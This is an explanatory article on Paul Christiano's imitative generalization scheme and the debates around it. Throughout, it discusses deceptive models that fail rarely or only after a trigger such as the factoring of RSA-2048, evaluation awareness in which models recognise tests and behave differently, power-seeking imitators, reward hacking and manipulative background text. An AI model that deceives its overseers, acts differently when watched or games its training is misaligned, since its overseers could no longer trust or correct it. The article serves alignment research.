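The remaining difficulty is judging how probable a claim is given the rest of Z. Suppose the rest of Z says that the roll of a four-sided die was in {1,2} and in {1,3}, so it must have been a 1. Adding the claim that it was in {1,4} leaves P(Z) at 1/4, while adding {2,3} reduces it to 0. But the two additions are equally probable alone or combined with either one of the other claims, so a person who considered only one other claim at a time would judge them equally probable. It is easy to consider both other claims here, but if there were a million, the person would depend on an assistant to find the relevant ones. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

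## Does the network's own bias return when it is trained to imitate people?

Even if people judged Z perfectly and the search found an excellent Z*, most of the answers on D* would still come from f, a neural network that predicts people's answers. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether this only moves the original problem to f, since f has a strange prior too, and why f should be trusted more than a network trained directly on D.

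Christiano replied that people can label as many random samples from D* as they want, and that the questions they leave to the network also come from D*. He wrote that neural networks "are fine in that regime".

The husky example illustrates his point. Suppose D* has a million photos, 1% show huskies, and one husky in ten is on grass. Labellers use Z* to label 10,000 random photos from D*, including about 100 of huskies, of which about 10 are on grass. A network that identifies huskies by the snow around them, as one trained on D might, gets those 10 wrong, and training pushes it towards a better rule. The other 990,000 photos include about 990 of huskies on grass, which look much like the ones in the sample.

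The network's bias still has some effect. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human labels, would almost surely disagree on some new inputs, and that the architectures cause this disagreement. Christiano explained that when he wrote that the generalization now came entirely from human beliefs, he meant generalization from one source of questions to another.

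A third commenter asked about adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Christiano expected a classifier trained his way to be as vulnerable to them as existing ones are, because both only imitate people's judgments. An attacker's images are not random draws from D*, so the network's bias again determines how it labels them.

### Failures too rare for training to catch

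Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that drawing the training questions and later questions from the same source was enough. Suppose a network trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. Although it cannot tell the two sets apart, it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability 1/(10N) on each question.

The probability that it gives no such answer on the N training questions is

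(1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.90.

The probability that it gives at least one over the next 10N questions is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))¹⁰ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63.

The network passes the sample and still causes at least one catastrophe about 57% of the time. This risk grows as the network answers a larger share of the questions. If people answer 10,000 questions and the network answers 990,000, a network that fails once in 990,000 questions on average has a 99% chance of showing no failures in the sample and a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe on the rest.

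By Bayes's rule, the training data favour an honest imitator over one that is identical except for the rare catastrophic answers by a factor of only 1/0.90, or about 1.1. Whatever preference the network's bias had between the two before training is almost unchanged afterwards. Christiano's reply therefore holds for common mistakes, where a random sample from D* overrides the bias, but for failures this rare the bias does return.

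Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. He wrote that training on random samples from D* helps a lot because it makes the behaviour right in the limit of infinite data, but that with finite data, training can still find a deceptive model that misbehaves a small fraction of the time.

Christiano accepted this. He wrote that the scheme bounds only the average quality of the answers, and that designers need some other remedy for failures so rare that they never appear in training. He argued that the scheme was still progress, because without it "you weren't even in the game". One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first one fail, and people train the first model on those inputs. This works only if somebody can recognize a bad answer, and Z* lets a person do that for questions in D* that nobody could otherwise judge. Christiano aimed to reduce the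 problem to robustness, which some generalization of adversarial training might then solve.

More checking by people is not a practical substitute. If they check n random answers and find no catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean answers, that limit is 0.03%, which would still allow almost 300 catastrophes among the other 990,000. To bring the limit down to one expected catastrophe, they would have to check about three million answers, three times as many as the pool contains.

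Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the rate of failure before seeing any failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures in a system, as a process that produces inputs. It considers how likely that process is to produce an input that causes a catastrophic failure, even if it usually doesn't. The estimate applies to inputs from that process, so it is harder to use when the inputs come from a different source.

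### Hubinger's case for checkable answers

Hubinger thought Christiano's proposal had a real benefit, but that it was wrong to explain the benefit by saying that training and later cases come from the same source. He first argued that a network relies on a prior even then, because the training data don't determine which distribution produced them. For any training set and any new case outside it, someone can construct a distribution that could have produced the training set and that gives the new case whatever probability they like. A network that does well on new cases must therefore have a prior that favours the real distribution over all the others.

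Rohin Shah, who summarized Christiano's essays for a newsletter on AI alignment, recognized this as the no-free-lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Shah saw no safety implications in it, because if the theorem mattered in practice, a network would do badly on held-out data and nobody would deploy it. Hubinger answered that he cared about it because a malign agent could do well on held-out data and still be dangerous.

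Hubinger also argued that training and deployment cases never really come from the same source, because people use the first to adjust the network and the second to make decisions. A deceptive model might give more weight to the deployment cases.

He thought the real gain was verifiability. People can check any answer f gives by asking a person who has Z* the same question. By checking a random sample of answers, they can estimate how the network behaves on average in deployment. Amplification alone does not allow this when it has to generalize to new kinds of question. In that case, the ideal answer is either infeasible to compute, because it comes from an enormous tree of people consulting one another, or it depends on the very model being checked.

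If Z is too large to read, the person would use whatever aid the scheme already provides, such as debate. Hubinger noted that checking an answer is never harder than producing one, since the checker can always produce an answer and compare the two. Checking may be much easier if the checker can directly judge how likely a person with Z* would be to give that answer. But verifying answers to a wide range of questions requires a procedure that can justify any piece of knowledge starting only from human knowledge and reasoning. This requirement is demanding, but amplification and debate share it.

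### A forecast that depends on RSA-2048

Shah tested Hubinger's claim with an example from the COVID pandemic. D contains the number of new cases on each of the last 14 days, and D* contains the next 14 days, for which the number must be predicted. The search finds a Z* that predicts exp(0.1 × days since 17 February) new cases a day, a number that doubles about every seven days. People apply this formula to random days from D*, and a network learns to imitate them.

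Now suppose the network has instead learned to apply the formula unless somebody has factored RSA-2048, in which case it forecasts a billion cases and takes over the world while everyone hides at home. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had factored. Christiano had used it earlier to show a weakness of adversarial training. Anyone can check the two factors by multiplying them, so they prove that the number has been factored. People training the network beforehand cannot fake that proof, even if they know exactly what triggers the change, because they would have to factor the number themselves.

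Shah asked how verifiability helps with such a network. The network might show its work and reveal its dependence on RSA-2048, but that seemed to require tools for reading its internal reasoning. Hubinger replied that no such tools were necessary, because a deceptive model has much less freedom if people check its answers at random than if they trust them on the grounds that the data come from the same source. The model could also justify its answers, through debate for example, and people could reject any answer whose justification depended on how much time had passed.

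Shah then asked how this differed from the standard practice of testing on a held-back set, since people would be randomly splitting the deployment data into a part they check and a part they don't, then applying the usual guarantee for random samples. He also thought that verifiability faced the same obstacles as identical sources, since it fails if the network can predict which answers people will check. Hubinger agreed that it would fail in that case but didn't think it would be hard to choose the answers at random.

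By the end they agreed on most points. Hubinger accepted Shah's summary that a match between the training data and the checked data makes the network capable, while a match between the checked data and the deployment data makes it safe. On this view, it matters less for safety whether the training questions were typical. They still disagreed about Hubinger's further proposal to let people see the network's answer and its justification before judging it. Shah objected that this assumes whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger replied that debate already assumes something similar.

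How much random checking helps depends on how many bad answers it takes to do harm. Suppose people check 1% of answers throughout deployment, and the network starts giving only bad answers on the day somebody factors RSA-2048. On average they catch it after about 100 answers, and the chance that it gives 500 without being caught is under 1%. But if a single bad answer is enough to do harm, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks it. In Shah's example, people could do better by checking every forecast before acting on it. They would see at once from the formula that a billion cases was absurd. But checking every consequential answer this way would use up much of the labour that the network was supposed to save.

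Christiano later made this distinction precise in *Low stakes alignment*. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. If the source of questions changes, the system does badly for a while, but people retrain it on the new questions and the total loss stays small. His formal goal is for the system to come within about ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is how many decisions the system makes before people can retrain it on the results.

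Ignoring a constant factor, if k is 100, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most a tenth of the largest total loss those decisions could cause, and over 100 million decisions it is at most a hundredth. The bound is useless if a single decision can lose everything, because ρ is then as large as the total value at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems, and Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks. He still thought low-stakes situations could be dangerous, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could go wrong through many small steps without a sudden takeover.

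Christiano's answer to the objection that the network's bias returns when it learns to imitate people largely works when the stakes are low, because random samples and continual retraining keep correcting the bias. But they don't correct it in time if a single answer can be disastrous.

### Imitating people as a means to something else

Kokotajlo's and Shah's examples don't explain why training would produce such a network. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described one way this could happen. The scheme gives an AI system an incentive to generalize as people do, but that doesn't mean it will. The system might "want" power and answer as people would only because doing so currently helps it get power. Shah suggested that whatever solves this problem might also deal with unsafe priors. In that case, designers might not need human-like priors and could avoid the scheme, which is probably much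 harder to carry out than ordinary training.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* also says that the scheme does little about this danger, and that nobody seemed to have presented strong arguments to the contrary. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter later presented some in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so any argument that it would end in catastrophe needs careful justification at every step.

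They then examined the argument that a deceptive agent could arise inside the imitator, which they traced to Hubinger's work on learned optimization. They noted that its examples concern agents that learn from rewards. For an imitator, the argument assumes the agent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers during training affect how its weights change, and that its answers after training will affect the outside world.

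Cohen and Hutter saw no reason for an agent inside the network to believe that its choices affect anything beyond the current calculation, which ends when the network gives its answer. Such an agent exists only because it helps the network predict what people do. To do that, it has to know a lot about the world but not about its own effects on the world. It has never observed an effect beyond the calculation, and a model of the world that includes such effects is more complicated.

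Cohen and Hutter also doubted that the agent could survive training. To pass as human, the network must have some part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, and the agent's weights would be more useful doing something else. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent, however it behaves. Cohen and Hutter admitted that this argument was not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture and gets more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share weights, but they thought a more careful version would still hold.

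The first argument is strong against an imitator that often behaves unlike a person. It is weak against Kokotajlo's network, which is easy to tell from a person only if somebody happens to see one of its rare catastrophic answers. The claim that training gradually removes unused parts does apply to that network, because it depends on the weights having better uses, whether or not anybody sees a bad answer.

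The scheme also doesn't always rely on imitation alone. When Z is too large to read, Christiano allowed f to learn through debate. Cohen and Hutter reassured readers only about systems trained to be human-like, and warned that agents trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning are dangerous. A debater is not necessarily a long-term planner, but its training rewards persuasion rather than resemblance to a person.

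Their point about beliefs can be partly tested. Designers would probably start f from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, including descriptions of how people train and test AI systems. Such a network wouldn't have to work out from scratch that training and deployment exist, so the important question is whether it can apply that knowledge to a particular case.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

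Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange came from a genuine need or was constructed to probe the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

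Some of this may have causes other than models recognizing tests. Every model judged conversations written by one Claude model to be the most like real use, and which model had written the real conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Asking a model about evaluations may also make it suspect one. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

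*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that does not depend on asking the models. In all six models it examined, a simple linear formula applied to internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts well above chance. Training can also make models more likely to mention tests in their written reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run.

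A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognize the test, though. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Beam's developers compared how often their model mentioned being tested in evaluations and in real use, and gave the same warning in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

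Models that recognize a test sometimes act differently in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim that a network has no reason to represent its own situation, at least for a network that starts as a modern language model. It does not refute their view of pure imitators, because companies train these models with rewards after training them to predict text.

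The results cast less doubt on the assumption that training and later questions come from the same source. Most of the tests that models recognize are artificial. In Christiano's scheme, people draw the training questions at random from the questions they actually want answered, so the wording of a question doesn't show whether it is used for training.

An OpenAI experiment comes close to this arrangement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled points uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut off everything that followed, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This supports Christiano's preference for random samples of the real questions.

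Their forecasts of misbehaviour also show how the match can fail. For one kind of cheating, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate after release was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. So for f, both the questions and the conditions under which it answers have to match. The researchers also set about 0.003% of replies as the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30 times in a million replies.

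The assumption is safest when all of D* exists at the start. People can then shuffle the questions, label a sample, and have the network answer the rest in one batch, without a clock, news or tools that could reveal whether a question came from the labeled sample. The network would never see a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 unless the questions already contained it. The assumption is least safe when new questions keep arriving for months after training, because each one may contain evidence of the date. Even a single batch does not protect against failures as rare as those in Kokotajlo's example.

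## Could the background knowledge itself be manipulative?

Hubinger's check compares the network's answers with those of a person who has Z*, which catches the network's mistakes in imitating that person. But a false claim in Z* misleads both the person and the network, so their answers still agree. The search for Z therefore has to keep false claims out, but a misleading Z can score well on both the prior and the fit to D.

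### A text that misleads only on D*

Suppose D has 10,000 questions about whether drugs approved in past decades worked as well in ordinary use as in their trials. D* has the same kind of question about new drugs, including gene therapies, which don't appear in D. Text A gives general reasons why drugs tend to do worse outside trials. Text B repeats Text A and adds that doctors give a gene therapy only once, so no patient can forget a dose, and that trial results for these therapies hold up. Suppose the results don't hold up, because the benefit fades a few years after the trials end.

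Labellers answer every question in D the same way with either text. If they typically give the right answer a probability of 67%, the log probabilities sum to about −4,000 over D for both. The prior should favour A, because B contains every claim in A plus one more. If a careful reader thinks the extra claim is 30% likely given the rest, B's log prior is 1.2 lower. But people often judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one, and the point about forgotten doses could make all of B seem better informed.

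| Text | Log prior | Sum over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20.0 | −4,000 | −4,020.0 |
| B, judged carefully | −21.2 | −4,000 | −4,021.2 |
| B, if the extra detail impresses people | −19.5 | −4,000 | −4,019.5 |

In the last case the search returns B. For that to happen, people only have to find B about 1.65 times as probable as A, and a million more questions from the same source would not change the result. Labellers then expect gene therapies to hold up, and the network learns to give the same answers.

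If people had believed the claim all along, B would do little extra harm, since labellers given text A would rely on the same belief. The search adds another danger because it tries so many texts. Suppose people's estimates of log prior have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Among a million equally good texts, the most overrated one will score nearly 5 units too high. Barnes's repeated retraining corrects the prior model where it mispredicts people's judgments, but it doesn't correct errors in the judgments themselves.

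The sum over D can also reward persuasion. Suppose a rule of thumb gives the right answer to 90% of the questions in D. Labellers who read a cautious description of the rule give its answers 70% probability, while labellers who read that it follows from an invented law of chemistry give them 90%. The invented law gains about 0.116 per question, or 1,160 over all of D, far more than it is likely to lose for being implausible. A text that reported the 90% success rate would score as well, but only if labellers believed it.

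### Why the explanation has to do the predicting

A commenter on Barnes's post asked how the scheme differs from training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that nothing in that training makes the model's explanation match its actual reasoning. A network might forecast a drug's success from the name of the company that ran the trial and attach a sensible explanation about forgotten doses. It would earn the full reward and avoid the penalty, but the explanation would give people no idea how the network will answer questions about gene therapies.

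In Barnes's scheme, people use Z to make the predictions. An explanation in Z that sounds good but doesn't help them predict adds nothing to the sum over D.

But this tests Z as a whole, and the claim about gene therapies doesn't improve predictions on D. Designers could look for such claims by deleting one sentence at a time and checking whether the sum falls. Christiano's check for passages that complicate Z without improving predictions is similar. If designers removed every such passage, Z would contain nothing specific to new kinds of question. Labellers would have to reason about gene therapies from general claims that D had tested, which is safer but less useful.

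### Hidden content in Z and in f

Charlie Steiner raised a different possibility, that a large Z might contain patterns that mean nothing to people but give f information about the world. Steiner suggested requiring Z to be hard to distinguish from human writing, and expected this to greatly reduce the hidden content but not eliminate it. A filter strict enough to block everything incomprehensible would also prevent Z from containing more than people already know.

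Steiner was more worried about facts stored in f. Designers could penalize f for predicting too well when given a random Z, but that would only reward it for recognizing random Zs and "playing dead" by predicting badly. There is also no clear line between understanding language, which f has to do, and having a model of the world.

Christiano replies that f learns only to predict people's answers, which deals with both worries. Storing facts in f does not improve its training score. If part of Z is gibberish, a labeller will answer as though that part were blank, and f will learn to predict that answer.

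This is a good defence against secret codes if labellers see the texts the search favours. Between rounds of labelling, the search relies on f's estimates, and f is a network that may react to text in ways people don't. The defence doesn't protect against persuasion, which works by changing what the labeller believes.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

Research on subliminal learning shows that a network can pick up traits from text that seems meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the animal. They then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. For many animals, the student came to share the teacher's preference. The main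 cause was a shift along one direction in the student's internal activations, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the effect. These directions were much less useful for predicting a different model's output, which would explain why traits rarely pass between different models.

Subliminal learning is fragile. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), training on number sequences raised the rate at which one model named the wolf as its favourite animal from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate was only 12.9% without the general instructions that had been present in training. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. However, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts changed how they trained the student and produced the effect in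 two Llama models that normally show very little of it.

Subliminal learning changes a student model's weights by training it to reproduce a teacher's output, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Z is a single text that f takes as input, and f trains to reproduce people's answers, so these results don't show that Z could change f in this way. The risk is greater if amplification or debate replaces most of the human answers, because f would then train on the output of related models that may have started from the same weights.

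A hidden message can arise without anyone writing it. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models, without a teacher, to continue lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming a chosen animal. By leaving selected numbers out of the training signal, they changed the animal that the models named as their favourite. The search for Z also works by selection, so it could settle on a manipulative text even if nobody intended it. But the numbers that worked differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts that would influence people.

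### Searching for text that a model reads

Z is more like a prompt, which influences a model without changing its weights. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) told the model Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number sequences had worked for 7. They suggested that a model has too little internal space to keep every word and number separate, so some pairs become linked.

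Links this strong are unusual. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured the association between 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two Llama models. The average correlation was 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.08 in the larger. In two small Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits, the paper found no positive association when scoring each number as a whole.

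A low average is not very reassuring, because the search selects for exceptions. If f reacted to the number 23 as Qwen did, the search might favour a Z that mentions it. A labeller would ignore the number, so labelling questions with that Z would correct f. But the correction could fail if the number affected only a few kinds of question and none of them were in the sample.

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment much like the search for Z, but with a language model in place of the human reader. They took number sequences written by a model instructed to love an animal, then searched for the instruction that best helped the same model, with its weights fixed, predict those sequences. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the original instruction. Three existing search methods found gibberish with losses between 0.452 and 0.470. Variants that also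 favoured fluent text had losses between 0.511 and 0.558, and none of them named the animal.

Their own method first optimizes a list of numbers that stands in for an instruction, then asks the model to put that list into words and keeps the sentences that predict best. The resulting text was readable, scored 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

Steiner was therefore right that gibberish can be useful to a network, though, as Christiano argued, it would have been useless to a person. The success of readable text is encouraging, but the data here came from a short, readable instruction, and nobody knows whether the regularities in a real D can be described that way. When the researchers instead biased the model by altering its activations, their method was much less reliable. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a different text,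 possibly because a more generic one fitted the numbers better.

They also ran the search on human preference data selected to make models sycophantic. One recovered instruction contained a promise only to compliment people, followed by the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". The search measured only fit to the data, so an irrelevant addition could survive if it didn't harm the fit. The prior in Christiano's objective should penalize odd-sounding additions like this one, but it is much less likely to penalize the sentence about gene therapies.

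Biddulph and Carroll's work on optimized instructions is better evidence that Z would stay readable. Any strategy their method learns has to appear in the instructions, so when it discovered a reward hack (a way to exploit a loophole in the scoring), the instructions described it in plain language, and people could delete the description before using the instructions. But that search didn't reward instructions for looking innocent, whereas Prior(Z) rewards a text for seeming reasonable to its readers.

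### Is more persuasive text less accurate?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when a search favours persuasion. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In one condition, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Telling a version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the conditions estimated to be most persuasive,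 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16.0%.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, with each extra one adding about 0.30 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found the same pattern in a comparison with expert human persuaders. The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across conditions, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers constrained it.

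This matters for Prior(Z) because each added claim should lower the probability that all of Z is true. If people respond to a long list of claims as they did in these conversations, the search will favour longer texts and pick up errors along with them. The comparison is imperfect because changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from getting them to rate a text as probable, and labellers can take more time over Z and get help with it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a text that people only read may influence them less than the conversations did, though a Z that people consult through debate is closer to a conversation.

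A quiz experiment comes closer to what labellers do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered questions for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had incentives to succeed. People's accuracy rose when Claude argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones. A text that led labellers to wrong answers would lose points for each one on D, but not on D*, where nobody has the answers. Claude's advantage shrank over repeated interactions, though, which may help labellers who apply the same Z to thousands of questions.

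Explanations can mislead in the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. So a reader's sense that Z explains something well is weak evidence that Z is true, unless predictions on D support it.

### Can a malign learner produce a safe prior?

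The danger could also come from an agent with aims of its own, rather than from a search that has none. Chantiel, a commenter on Christiano's essay, asked how a learner whose own prior may be malign could learn a prior that people know to be safe. An agent that could influence the system's beliefs through the system's original prior would have reason to corrupt the new one too, to keep that influence. Chantiel could think of only two remedies. The learner might be too weak to hide anything in the prior it produces, or people might understand its workings well enough to verify that the prior is safe. But the agent would try to make the new prior look safe to any tools they used. Nobody replied to the comment.

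Another commenter, Ofer, raised a more extreme problem. Given unlimited data, even training on random samples might select a network whose calculations exploit a flaw in the computer running the training. People's labels would then no longer determine what the network learned.

Christiano's design partly answers Chantiel, because people's judgments of plausibility set the target, even though a network can propose texts and predict those judgments. If a malign network proposed only bad texts, a better text from another model or a person would be judged more plausible. If the network's predictions of people's judgments were often wrong, the random samples that people label would reveal the errors.

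Random samples control the average quality of many judgments, but the search ends by choosing one Z*, and every answer in D* depends on it. Christiano's argument for low-stakes decisions doesn't cover this choice. An agent that understood its readers would only need them to accept one text like B. People can at least spend far more effort on this choice than on any single answer. They could have separately trained models attack each claim in the leading candidates, and look hardest at claims that D doesn't test. This would fail if the attacking models shared the agent's aims, or if readers still believed a false claim after hearing the arguments against it.

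## Why did Christiano turn to asking models directly what they know?

People who distrust a claim in Z can argue about it, because it is in their own language. But during 2021 Christiano became more concerned about a Z that predicts D extremely well but whose terms match nothing people care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why. He had started from the danger that training produces a capable agent with its own goal, and he hoped that imitative generalization would let people learn what such an agent knows without building it. But if the agent cared only about what a camera will show, people could take over its whole model of the world and still be unable to tell whether the actions it favours are dangerous, because the model might have no terms for the harms they worry about. They would need a way to ask what the model knows about those harms.

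### Letting the network do the translating

Christiano began with the problem, from his essay on inaccessible information, of a network that gives whatever answer people will accept. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a network is given video of the last few days and answers questions about what happens next. Suppose it infers that somebody will blackmail Alice. An honest network reports this when asked, but a network that predicts what the people who label the training data would say leaves out the blackmail if the blackmailer has fooled them.

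In ordinary training, a network learns both a model of the world and a translation from that model into human concepts, so its inductive bias chooses the translation. Imitative generalization suggests having the network learn only the model, while people judge which translations are plausible. Christiano still thought this scheme was part of the solution, but in this post he set it aside and tried to correct the bias while having one network learn both the model and the translation.

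His correction relies on counting bits. Suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, a rule for predicting people's answers takes 1,000 more, and a rule for translating honestly into English takes 10,000 more. A learner that prefers short descriptions will predict people's answers. The rule for doing so is shorter because the model of the world already contains people who speak English, and the rule only has to point to them.

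Christiano proposed learning both rules first, along with part of the model of the world. The learner then fills in the rest, including how people behave, so that the two rules agree on a set of reliably labelled questions. Most descriptions of people would make them use English differently from the honest rule. If only one description in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes the rules agree, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The two rules together take 11,000 bits to specify, so the net total is 1,000 bits, the same as for predicting people's answers alone.

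That only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano would add questions that people get wrong at first but right after a thorough investigation. A network that predicts the first answers fails on these. A network that predicts the result of the investigation gets them right, but he assumed describing the investigation takes 2,000 bits, which leaves the honest rule 1,000 bits ahead. People would also have to judge only pairs in which they are sure one answer is better, to avoid marking down honest answers.

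The post keeps the scheme's aim of controlling how a network generalizes, but it drops the readable Z and people's judgment of plausibility. The resulting proposal depends on quantities nobody can measure. Christiano called its assumptions somewhat heroic and thought almost none of its specifics were likely to turn out to be right. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a collaborator's follow-up, identified many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

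Christiano then described the simpler strategy he had been trying to repair in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Designers train a system to do a task, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They hope it will learn to report what it knows. For example, if it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should say so, and if it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, it should say that too.

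Christiano had traditionally avoided asking models directly what they know because he feared the system would learn to game its training. He still believed that something like amplification and imitative generalization was necessary, but he now thought a working combination might have more in common with direct questioning than he had expected. Neural networks would sometimes have to translate between what a model is thinking and human language. This fits his later view that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network, which people can't simply read. But different translators could agree wherever people can check them, and the translating network's inductive bias would then determine which one training produces. Imitative generalization was supposed to prevent this.

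### Two models of the world that don't match

Christiano's next post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), describes a case that defeats the bit-counting remedy. A person has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability P for each, and a function O that gives the video a camera would record in each one. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. Given a video ω and a question q, there are two ways to answer:

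IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

To answer a question in the intended way, the AI works out which histories are likely in its own model, uses a map c to turn them into histories that a person would recognize, and gets the answer from those. HumanAnswer instead computes what a person would conclude from the video, without using the AI's understanding. Suppose somebody hacks the camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. If the AI's model represents the hack, c produces a history with a hacked camera and no cat, while HumanAnswer outputs that there is a cat.

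The description of the honest rule now has to include c, which could be very long if, for example, the AI classifies plants in a way that has no category for trees. HumanAnswer needs only a description of the human model. Christiano suspected that this description would be short, because people may have arrived at their model by looking for simple explanations.

Because c maps to concepts that people understand, designers might write it down in readable form, or as a neural network plus some readable data. Imitative generalization would then have a smaller role, as a way to search for c. Z would be a dictionary between two models of the world, and people would judge whether its entries are plausible. Christiano also considered requiring that c treat similar situations similarly. If the hack becomes slightly visible, HumanAnswer switches from "there is a cat" to "the camera is broken", while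 an honest map gives "the camera is broken" both before and after. He couldn't turn either idea into an algorithm.

Christiano was less worried about things people have no concept of, such as unfamiliar tiny machines. He tentatively thought that events people can't understand cause problems only if they have consequences people do understand, and that an honest AI could report those consequences.

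### The search for a worst case

By December 2021 Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center, and his report with Cotra and Xu superseded the post on mismatches. The report's running example is a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to understand. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. That sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

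The predictor forecasts the video correctly, so it seems to know about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a second output, the reporter, which would answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting the reporter to answer honestly. A direct translator is a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

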